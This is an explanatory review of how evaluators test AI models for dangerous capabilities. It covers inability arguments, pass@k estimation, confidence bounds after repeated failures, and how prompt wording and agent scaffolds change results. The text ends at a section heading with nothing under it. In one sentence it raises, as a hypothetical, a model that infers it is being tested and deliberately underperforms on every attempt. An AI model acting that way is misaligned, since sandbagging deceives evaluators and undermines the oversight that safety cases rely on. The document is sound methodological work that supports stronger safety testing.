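# Varying prompts and scaffolds across repeated attempts in AI capability tests

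## What do repeated failures show about what a model cannot do?

In a capability test, an evaluator gives an AI model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and records whether the model completes it. Many such tests exist to rank models. Others are for safety, when a developer or a government institute wants to know before a release whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or help a novice build a weapon. Software can often do the grading. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of state AI institutes, limits its best-practice guidance to automated tests of this kind. An evaluator can repeat an automated test hundreds of times for little more than the cost of the computing.

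If the model fails, its developer may want to cite the failure as a reason to release it. People in the field call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early full statement of the idea, requires that the system be unable to cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even if its developer published it with every restriction removed.

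Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable a serious real-world harm, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which they can run and on which success goes together with the feared ability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to cyberattacks. They start from a risk model, such as a person without technical skills using the AI to break into critical infrastructure. As proxy tasks they choose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a computer system. They then set a threshold and test the model. A score below the threshold supports the claim that the model adds no unacceptable risk by that route. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such inability arguments as core to the safety cases developers had made by then, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024)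 predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on them until systems crossed the thresholds.

Several steps in that argument can fail. One is elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Goemans and colleagues list poor elicitation among the ways the whole argument can fail, since a model that failed because the evaluator asked poorly might succeed for someone with a better approach.

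### Why one failure proves little

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step the software draws the next piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely candidate, while higher values make it pick less likely ones more often. The same input can therefore lead to a success on one attempt and a failure on the next. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same probability problem 20 times, and it got the answer right half the time.

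An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on one task, scored as success or failure. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it starts, including the task instructions and the *system prompt*, which is standing text in which a developer sets the model's role and rules. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages its context (the text it can use at a given moment), carries out its actions and determines when it stops. A *variant* is one version of the prompt or scaffold for a task. The *success rate* is the probability that one attempt at a given task with a given variant succeeds.

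Success rates differ widely between tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model, and printed three example problems on which its success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the second problem fails 83% of the time, but ten attempts would produce at least one success about 84% of the time. A single attempt at the third is almost certain to fail, but a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time. Across all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

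### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Users who fail once can try again, so evaluators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The evaluator doesn't know p. The crude way round this is to make k attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. That is right on average but very noisy, because each task contributes a bare yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, where n is at least k (they used 200 attempts for values of k up to 100), count the c successes, and compute

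1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, picked from the n, that contain no success. Averaging the result over the tasks gives the score for the benchmark.

Substituting the observed share of successes, c/n, for p in the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Take a task with a true success rate of one half, and let both n and k be 2. The true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts produce no success a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The substitution returns 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, which averages 0.625. The estimator of Chen and colleagues returns 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75, the true value. The substitution is biased because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, so guessing p too low raises the estimated chance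 of failure by more than guessing it too high by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k, so a laboratory using the substitution could improve its score just by sampling more.

They also found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts, k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because a higher temperature gives more diverse answers and only one has to be right. Changing the temperature varies the model's answers but not the prompt.

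### The bound after no successes

When every attempt fails, c is zero and the estimator returns 0 for every k, whether the evaluator made a hundred attempts or ten thousand. An upper bound on the success rate does reflect the number of attempts, because it falls as the number of failures grows.

Medical statisticians met the same problem in small trials where no patient suffers the side effect they are looking for. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact answer in two lines. If the success rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Set that equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

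upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent attempts, the evaluator can rule out any success rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. For n = 100, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.9705, so the bound is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

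| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound on the success rate | 3/n | Highest pass@10 still possible at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 2.95% |

The last column matters because a misuser may get more than one try. A hundred failures are still consistent with a success rate of 2.95%, and at that rate someone with a hundred tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Carter and Woolson warn their medical readers against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients had no side effects, and the same arithmetic applies to a model's failed attempts.

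For tasks with several steps, the number of deployment attempts for which repeated test failures can rule out a likely success depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task of four steps, each tested ten times from a prepared starting point without a success. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

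An evaluator also has to be clear about what n counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares figures published by three developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. In Google's Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. The formula gives the same result for thirty failed tasks as for thirty failed attempts at one task, even though these are different findings.

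### One cause behind a hundred failures

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent draws with one common success rate. Pass@k also assumes independence, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that this condition holds when the evaluator samples each answer separately for the same prompt. A hundred such runs of one prompt therefore give a valid bound, but only on the success rate for that prompt. Evaluators make a mistake when they report it as a limit on the model.

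Suppose a model has to recover a password from a server, and the instructions include the sentence "Do not change any files." The evaluator means the files on the server, but the model treats the sentence as a ban on writing files anywhere. It never writes the short script that the task requires, so it fails. When the sentence is changed to "Do not change any files on the server", the model succeeds 20% of the time. A hundred runs with the first wording all fail, which gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the success rate with that wording, far below the actual rate with the second.

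Suppose three in ten of the prompts competent evaluators would write for this task contain the trap, and the other seven give a success rate of 20%. The average success rate across all the prompts is then 14%. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 14% chance of success, would all fail about three times in ten million, but an evaluator who writes one prompt and repeats it a hundred times will see a hundred failures about three times in ten.

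Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate an evaluator observes is a property of the model together with the elicitation procedure, scoring rule and sampling protocol. A failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that a capable model would have been less likely to fail under the same procedure. With the trapped wording, a capable model and an incapable one both fail every time, so a hundred failures don't help tell them apart. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example in which one hidden variable, fixed for a whole series of attempts, makes them all succeed or all fail. A hundred failures then provide only as much information as one, and the 95% upper bound on the average success rate after a single failure is 95%.

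Repeated failures may share a cause other than the task's wording, such as a scaffold that cuts the model off too early. Kaur also raises the possibility that a model infers it is being tested and adopts a policy of underperforming on every attempt, in which case rewording the task may not help either.

### Two designs, and what each one samples

An evaluator who can run a hundred attempts can divide them in two ways. *Fixed-prompt resampling* repeats one prompt and scaffold, so the attempts differ only by randomness in the model's generation and in the environment it acts in. *Rotation* spreads the attempts over many variants of the prompt or scaffold, such as twenty wordings with five attempts each. The variants have to be *equivalent*, meaning that they leave the task, its correct solutions and its intended difficulty unchanged.

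The right design depends on the population of prompts the claim is about. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for test questions in its report AI 800-3 (2026). It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy over the broader population of similar questions, which it calls generalized accuracy. The two may differ and need different calculations, according to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. If a company ships a product that always sends one locked prompt, repeating that prompt is the right test. If the claim is about people who will describe the task in their own words, the relevant population is all the wordings they might use, and a hundred runs of one wording sample only one member of that population.

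An average over either population is not enough to support an inability argument, which has to hold for the best prompt that a determined user would find. An average success rate of 1% over fifty variants could mean that 49 never work and one works half the time. *Safety Cases* therefore requires the red team, the group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, to be about as good at finding such prompts as the users will be. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators facing sophisticated attackers to keep revising prompts and scaffolds until further work brings little improvement. Kaur argues that a null result, however many attempts it is based on, barely changes the odds that the model could produce a harmful output under some procedure.

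Rotating through variants at least gives the evaluator a chance of finding one that works. The size of this advantage depends on how much success rates differ between equivalent variants. If every reasonable wording had the same success rate, a hundred runs of one wording would be exactly as useful as one run each of a hundred wordings.

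## How much do wording and formatting change a model's results?

Researchers have measured the effect of wording and formatting mostly on question-answering benchmarks, by rewriting the prompt, asking the same questions again and comparing the scores. In a much-cited early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a method called FormatSpread, which keeps a prompt's words and changes only the separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh (2026) recounts in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The largest gap was in Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

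Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions instead. They evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that a paraphrase could change both a model's score and its rank among the others. All the models in these two studies are now at least two years old. Larger models of that generation were no steadier across prompts. Sadrieh cites a comparison of Llama 2 chat models by Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in which going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the average score but also slightly raised the standard deviation across prompts, from 0.133 to 0.156. The largest model scored 9.4% on its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best.

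Researchers in this area mostly measure how far a bad prompt can lower a score, because they suspect that tidy benchmarks overstate what models can do. An evaluator arguing that a model lacks an ability has the opposite worry, that a different prompt would have raised the score. The same experiments can help with both concerns, but the evaluator has to look for gains as well as losses.

### Eight models and four kinds of change

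Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran a broader test on newer models. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks, among them MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and changed the prompts in four ways:

- word-level changes, such as typos, dropped filler words like "of" and "to", split or merged words, and stray spaces;
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text;
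- augmentation, which adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase;
- paraphrasing by GPT-4o, which replaced words, rearranged the syntax or rewrote the question freely.

A change counted as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes against that rule and rejected five. Three human annotators checked a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

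The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the original prompt and the worst change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, so GPT-5's row probably understates what the model can do.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
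| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, but these changes were heavy. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error, and nobody writes a capability test that way. The paraphrases are much closer to what a second competent evaluator would have written, and for seven of the eight models they barely change the average score. GPT-5 is the exception, but the size of its drop is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.4 points) because the effect differs so much between benchmarks.

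Some changes improved scores. Padding the prompt with spaces raised Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 80.1%, and the paraphrases raised the two Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. The standard prompt was therefore not the best one, even on benchmarks that developers have used for years. But these average gains are too small to make a model that looks incapable look capable.

### Steady averages and unsteady items

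The 0.38 points for Opus 4.5 could mean that paraphrasing left its answers alone. It could also mean that the model lost some questions and gained almost as many others, since an average registers only the difference. Romanou and colleagues therefore also looked at what happens to each question. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under one version of the prompt, and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y splits into two parts:

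Var(Y) = Var_questions(mean of Y over versions) + Mean_questions(variance of Y over versions).

The first part is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard, and the second is large when the model gets the same question right under one version and wrong under another. The paper's brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

For example, a model might answer 100 questions in each of two wordings, getting 70 right with both and 10 wrong with both. Of the other 20, it gets ten right only with the first wording and ten right only with the second. Accuracy is 80% with either wording, so comparing the averages shows no effect. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance across wordings is 0.25 for each of the 20 questions whose result changes and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The brittleness score is this average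 as a share of the total variance, 0.05/0.16, or 31%.

Romanou and colleagues found scores of roughly 50% for most of the open models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had lower scores, though still above about 25%. These scores pool all four kinds of change, including typos, which mostly lower accuracy, so they don't show how many questions flip under paraphrasing alone.

Sadrieh has more direct evidence that rewording a prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others. In four fine-tuned models from two families, a single template (the fixed wording placed around each example) was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. The interaction between the template and the particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A capability test of one dangerous task has only one item, so a wording that is no better than the original across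 a benchmark may still be the one that works on that task.

A serious limit of the Brittlebench score is that it counts randomness in the model's generation as an effect of the prompt, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under every wording, one run per wording would still produce a mixture of successes and failures, and the method would attribute all of that variance to wording. They acknowledge this and call their prompt component an upper bound. They ran Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should keep the noise small for that model. They also point out that a harsher set of prompt changes would automatically raise the scores.

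For someone repeating a single task, the useful figure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in that task's outcomes that comes from differences between variants. Estimating it requires several runs of each variant.

### Changing one character

The most extreme recent results come from changing a single character. Benchmark prompts often include a few worked examples before the real question, with a separator between them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the exclamation mark, and left everything else unchanged. MMLU accuracy differed between the best and worst separators by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could rank any of the three models first by choosing the separator. Larger size did not reduce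 the effect here either. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version.

GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" as the separator to 33.0% with "?". A gap between best and worst depends entirely on the two extremes, and it can only grow as researchers add more variants. The mean across all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. GPT-4o was moderately sensitive to most separators, but the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the total squared deviation. Without it, the standard deviation would be under 6 points.

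An evaluator who happened to choose the question mark as the separator would have underestimated GPT-4o by more than 35 points, however often they repeated the test. Su and colleagues also found an easy partial remedy: telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Benchmark software often uses rigid rules to decide whether an answer is correct. It may look for a letter in a particular place, or ignore the model's written reply and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, the rule marks it wrong, and the score falls even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

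Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both by the usual rules and by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Careful rules did nearly as well as the judge. On MATH, where the software checks whether two expressions are equivalent, accuracy varied little between templates under either scoring method.

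The objection probably explains some of the worst figures in Brittlebench. When Romanou and colleagues included worked examples and padded the prompt with quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%. A model that scores so far below chance is probably often failing to put a letter inside the answer tag, the only place the software checks for an answer, rather than choosing wrong answers. Such failures may also affect the separator results, but they are unlikely to explain them fully, since Su and colleagues found that good separators direct more of a model's attention to the parts of the examples that it needs.

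Even with better scoring, a model can get a question right under one template and wrong under another. In the same paper, Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The graders reached the same verdict for all 12 templates on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 68% for MATH and 52% for GPQA. The software always picked the most likely next token, so sampling noise should not explain the changes. Guessing could explain part of the GPQA figure, because GPQA is multiple choice and a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently when the prompt changes. It can't easily explain the MATH figure, because there the model has to produce the answer itself.

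The authors read the 73% as a sign of robustness. That seems fair for ranking models on a whole benchmark, but the remaining 27% is what matters when claiming that a model can't do a particular task.

### Tasks that software scores by running the result

None of the six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?* involves running anything, whereas many safety tests do. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the software compares the string the model submits with the hidden flag. A flag can be written only one way, so strict matching won't reject a correct answer as long as the model submits what it found. The objection is therefore much weaker for such tasks, but it still applies when a model recovers the flag and reports it in the wrong place, or writes correct code and surrounds it with text that won't run.

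Romanou and colleagues included one benchmark of this sort, HumanEval, which uses unit tests to check the programs a model writes. Word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen 3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. These results are close to worthless for the purpose here, even though they look like the strongest evidence of sensitivity in the literature. The changes split words inside the code that the models had to continue, and the models copied the broken names into their own programs, which then crashed. An evaluator should not count such a prompt as an equivalent variant.

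The milder changes are more informative. Padding lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen 3 32B to 30.7% and that of Llama 3.3 70B to 36.8%. Augmentation lowered them to 17.8% and 40.2%, respectively. So wording still affects results when programs are scored by running them, although the scores alone can't distinguish faulty programs from working ones presented in a format the grader couldn't use.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, augmentation *raised* Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%, so the standard prompt had evidently failed to bring out what the model could do. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a GSM8K score of 69.8% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in a different set-up. GSM8K scoring only extracts and checks a final number, so some of the 70B model's missing points may again be due to answers in the wrong format.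 In either case, an evaluator who reported 53.8% as the model's ability would have understated it.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, designed an experiment to address the scoring objection. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each turned short verbal accounts of theories into small sets of equations. Half of the prompts gave the statements as connected prose, and the other half gave the same statements under headings such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". Software ran the programs and compared their behaviour, with no text matching and no model as judge. Panossian's preregistered hypotheses were that the structured layout would make the two models' programs more alike and easier to pair up. The results supported neither. Pairing stayed at chance, with scores between 0.47 and 0.52 against a target of 0.80. One measure of distance between programs did move as predicted,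 but the size of the shift varied about tenfold with the method of analysis. The experiment compares programs with each other and doesn't record whether any of them solved a task, so it is only indirect evidence about success rates. It does show that layout need not matter much when the scoring is strict and the words stay the same.

In *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents programming tasks written the way real users write their requests, the realistic requests could change measured performance substantially. But the benchmark varies the information in a request as well as its style, and statements of the desired behaviour and of the user's motivation were especially valuable. A request that leaves out what the program should do is a harder task, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

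### Reasoning models

Newer models usually generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This might make them less sensitive to odd wording, since restating the problem gives them a chance to recover from it. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method for working through the options, and the third allowed only the letter of the answer.

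No model's accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the data were good enough to establish that every difference was within two points. However, five of the eight models scored between 96% and 99%, so they had almost no room to improve. Inability arguments, by contrast, concern tasks that a model nearly always fails.

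The two smallest models are more useful, because they scored around 60%. Their averages moved by no more than 1.5 points between prompts, but their results varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent. Noise can also easily look like a prompt effect. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the two, the 8-billion-parameter model, scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference that disappeared on the 1,037 questions. Ku compares averages, so the study doesn't show how many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

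The results for typing errors are less reassuring. Zhu and colleagues replaced one character with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words of each prompt. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, fell from an average of 90.8% to 81.5% on four benchmarks with reasoning turned off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning turned on. They tested this model on only about 100 questions per benchmark, so the exact difference between the 9.3-point and 14.7-point drops is uncertain, but there is no sign that reasoning protected it. Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning helped Opus 4.5 slightly. Word-level changes lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points, or 2.4 points when it was asked to reason step by step.

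A typo that a human reader hardly notices can greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. Before the model reads a prompt, software cuts the text into familiar pieces, often whole words, and a misspelt word breaks into several rare fragments. Zhu and colleagues found that these fragments draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention and give it the wrong content. In four open models, accuracy hardly changed when prompts were lengthened with "um" or "you know", which doesn't break any words. Typos did the most harm on tasks with several steps of arithmetic. Damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures there, presumably because context lets a reader guess a garbled word but not a garbled quantity.

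For models released in 2026, the evidence is thin and mostly about typos, which careful evaluators rarely make. We can't infer from the typo results how GPT-5.4 or its successors respond to a competent rewording of a hard task.

### Can training remove the sensitivity?

If developers could train models to ignore wording, evaluators would have less reason to vary it. The studies that Sadrieh reviews found that ordinary instruction tuning, in which a model learns from many examples of requests and good responses, raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh compared several ways of training four models on multiple paraphrases of each request and found that most raised accuracy without reliably making individual answers more consistent.

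The thesis attributes the problem to how training updates the model's parameters. Each paraphrase of an example yields its own adjustment to each parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two paraphrases yielded adjustments in opposite directions. Standard training averages the adjustments, so the opposing ones cancel, and the update loses about a fifth of its total size.

Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, resolve the conflict before averaging. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest suggestions, finds the majority direction for each parameter, and averages only the suggestions in that direction. Prompt-DARE discards suggestions at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, then applies the same direction and averaging steps. When all of a model's parameters were trainable, these methods nearly halved the variance per example with little loss of accuracy.

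Halving the sensitivity is a real improvement, but half of it remains. Other remedies don't require retraining, such as asking the same question in several wordings and combining the answers, but Sadrieh notes that the sensitivity returns as soon as one stops using them. An evaluator normally receives a finished model and can't retrain it. Even a developer that had trained its model to be less sensitive would need to test several wordings to find out whether the training had worked on the dangerous tasks.

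## How much does the scaffold change a model's results?

In most of the wording experiments, the model reads one prompt and writes one answer. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need an *agent*, a model that works through many steps by running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. The scaffold runs this loop and controls what the model sees at each step and what happens to what it writes, so changing the scaffold can alter much more than rewording the instructions can.

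### The parts of a scaffold

*Prompt assembly* is how the software builds the text for each step from the task, the standing instructions and the earlier messages. Some scaffolds divide the work between several calls to the same model, each with its own prompt. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a scaffold in which a planner without tools writes a plan and an executor starts from a fresh prompt containing that plan. The planner is told to restate the answer format so that the executor doesn't miss it. Without that instruction, the executor might find the right answer but fail because it used the wrong format.

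The *tool list* sets which actions the model can take and how the software describes them. If a flaw in a program shows up only when the program runs, a model that can't run code will probably miss it on every attempt.

When a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, the scaffold has to drop or shorten some of it, which is called *context management*. In Starace's experiment, the software removed old messages that contained web addresses. When Claude models later tried to open one of those addresses, Anthropic's web-fetching tool rejected the address because it no longer appeared in the conversation. This error cut short 314 attempts.

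*Error handling* covers what happens when a tool call goes wrong. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, comes with four scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found that one of these scaffolds ends the run if the model writes a malformed tool call, while another tolerates the same mistake. They also ran GPT-4o 30 times on a data-collection task of their own. Every run began with a request for page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request but marked the error as worth retrying. The model eventually tried another page number in 14 runs, all of which succeeded, but kept sending the identical request in the other 16, all of which failed. An error message explaining that pages start at 1 would probably have prevented most of these failures.

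Finally, the *stopping rule* determines when a run ends. It may depend on a limit on steps or output, on the model submitting an answer, or on a second check of that answer. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks required the model to submit 750 cleaned records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens in total (tokens are the pieces in which a model reads and writes text). The scaffold allowed only 6,000 tokens for ordinary models and 12,000 for reasoning models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and accuracy, this limited ordinary models to about 0.26 and reasoning models to about 0.46. The best of the six models tested scored 0.127. More attempts under the same limits would not have shown how well the models could do the task. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded the task from their main results.

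### Three scaffolds on the same questions

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, which call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace took 139 of them, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one, and gave each of five models three attempts per question with each of three scaffolds. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance, and GAIA's own software scored the answers. The scaffolds were:

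- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools;
- planner-actor-rater, in which one prompt plans, another carries out the plan, and a third judges the answer and can send it back for more work;
- planner-then-executor, the two-stage design described above.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions, followed by the gap between the best and worst scaffolds in percentage points. It leaves out the 314 attempts that ended with the web-address error.

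| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, harder questions | Gap, easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

The headline 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had web search, and it had no text editor. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with identical tools differ by only 1.3 points. The web-address error affected only the two planning scaffolds, probably more often on questions that needed a long search, so leaving out the affected attempts may inflate these scaffolds' scores. Counting those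 attempts as failures reduces Opus's gap to 14 points.

The comparison between the two planning scaffolds is cleaner. Switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor cut Haiku's score from 51% to 25% but, oddly, raised Gemini's from 75% to 86%. The other three models' scores changed by less than five points. An evaluator who used the same one of these scaffolds for every model would have underestimated either Haiku or Gemini.

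Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst of three scores fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels of difficulty, which may be partly noise, because three scores nearly always differ a little even when the scaffold makes no difference.

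Error handling may explain some of the pattern. On the harder questions, ReAct runs averaged 22 tool calls, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Among runs that hit a tool error, 38% still ended in a correct answer with ReAct, compared with 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. Starace reports these figures without claiming to know the cause.

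These models ran with their reasoning modes turned off, so the gaps may be different in normal use. In a study that Starace cites, Gringras (2026) ran 62,808 tests of model safety in four set-ups and found that scaffolds had little effect once the answer format was held constant. But that study measured how safely models behave, which may depend less on tools and memory than finishing a long task does.

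### Fifteen tasks are too few

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on τ-bench, where the agent serves an online shop's customer, played by another language model. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with all four of the benchmark's scaffolds, once on each of 15 tasks. GPT-4o's results varied the most, from 6 tasks solved with its worst scaffold to 10 with its best, a difference of 0.267 in the average score.

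They then repeated one combination, Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold, without changing anything. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or from 11 tasks to 13. So chance alone changed the score by half as much as the largest difference between scaffolds.

Comparing results task by task gives only weak evidence that the scaffold matters. GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds produced different results on eight tasks, with six favouring the better scaffold and two favouring the worse. If the scaffold made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The splits for the other two models were no more convincing.

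Comparing only the best and worst scores makes this worse. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each task with every scaffold, its score on 15 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best and worst of four such scores would differ by about 0.26 on average, almost exactly the swing that Zhang and colleagues observed. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model solves some of them nearly always and others almost never, so the true noise is probably smaller, but a single run per task can't show by how much.

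The scaffold may have a real effect. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which would happen about one time in 16 if each model's ranking of the scaffolds were random. For Sonnet 4.6, swapping the best scaffold for the worst changed the result on five tasks, compared with two for the plain rerun. Zhang and colleagues present the comparison as a rough estimate, and it supports nothing firmer. To separate the scaffold's effect from chance, they would have needed to run each task many times with each scaffold and measure how much identical runs vary.

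### Why more tasks don't make up for few scaffolds

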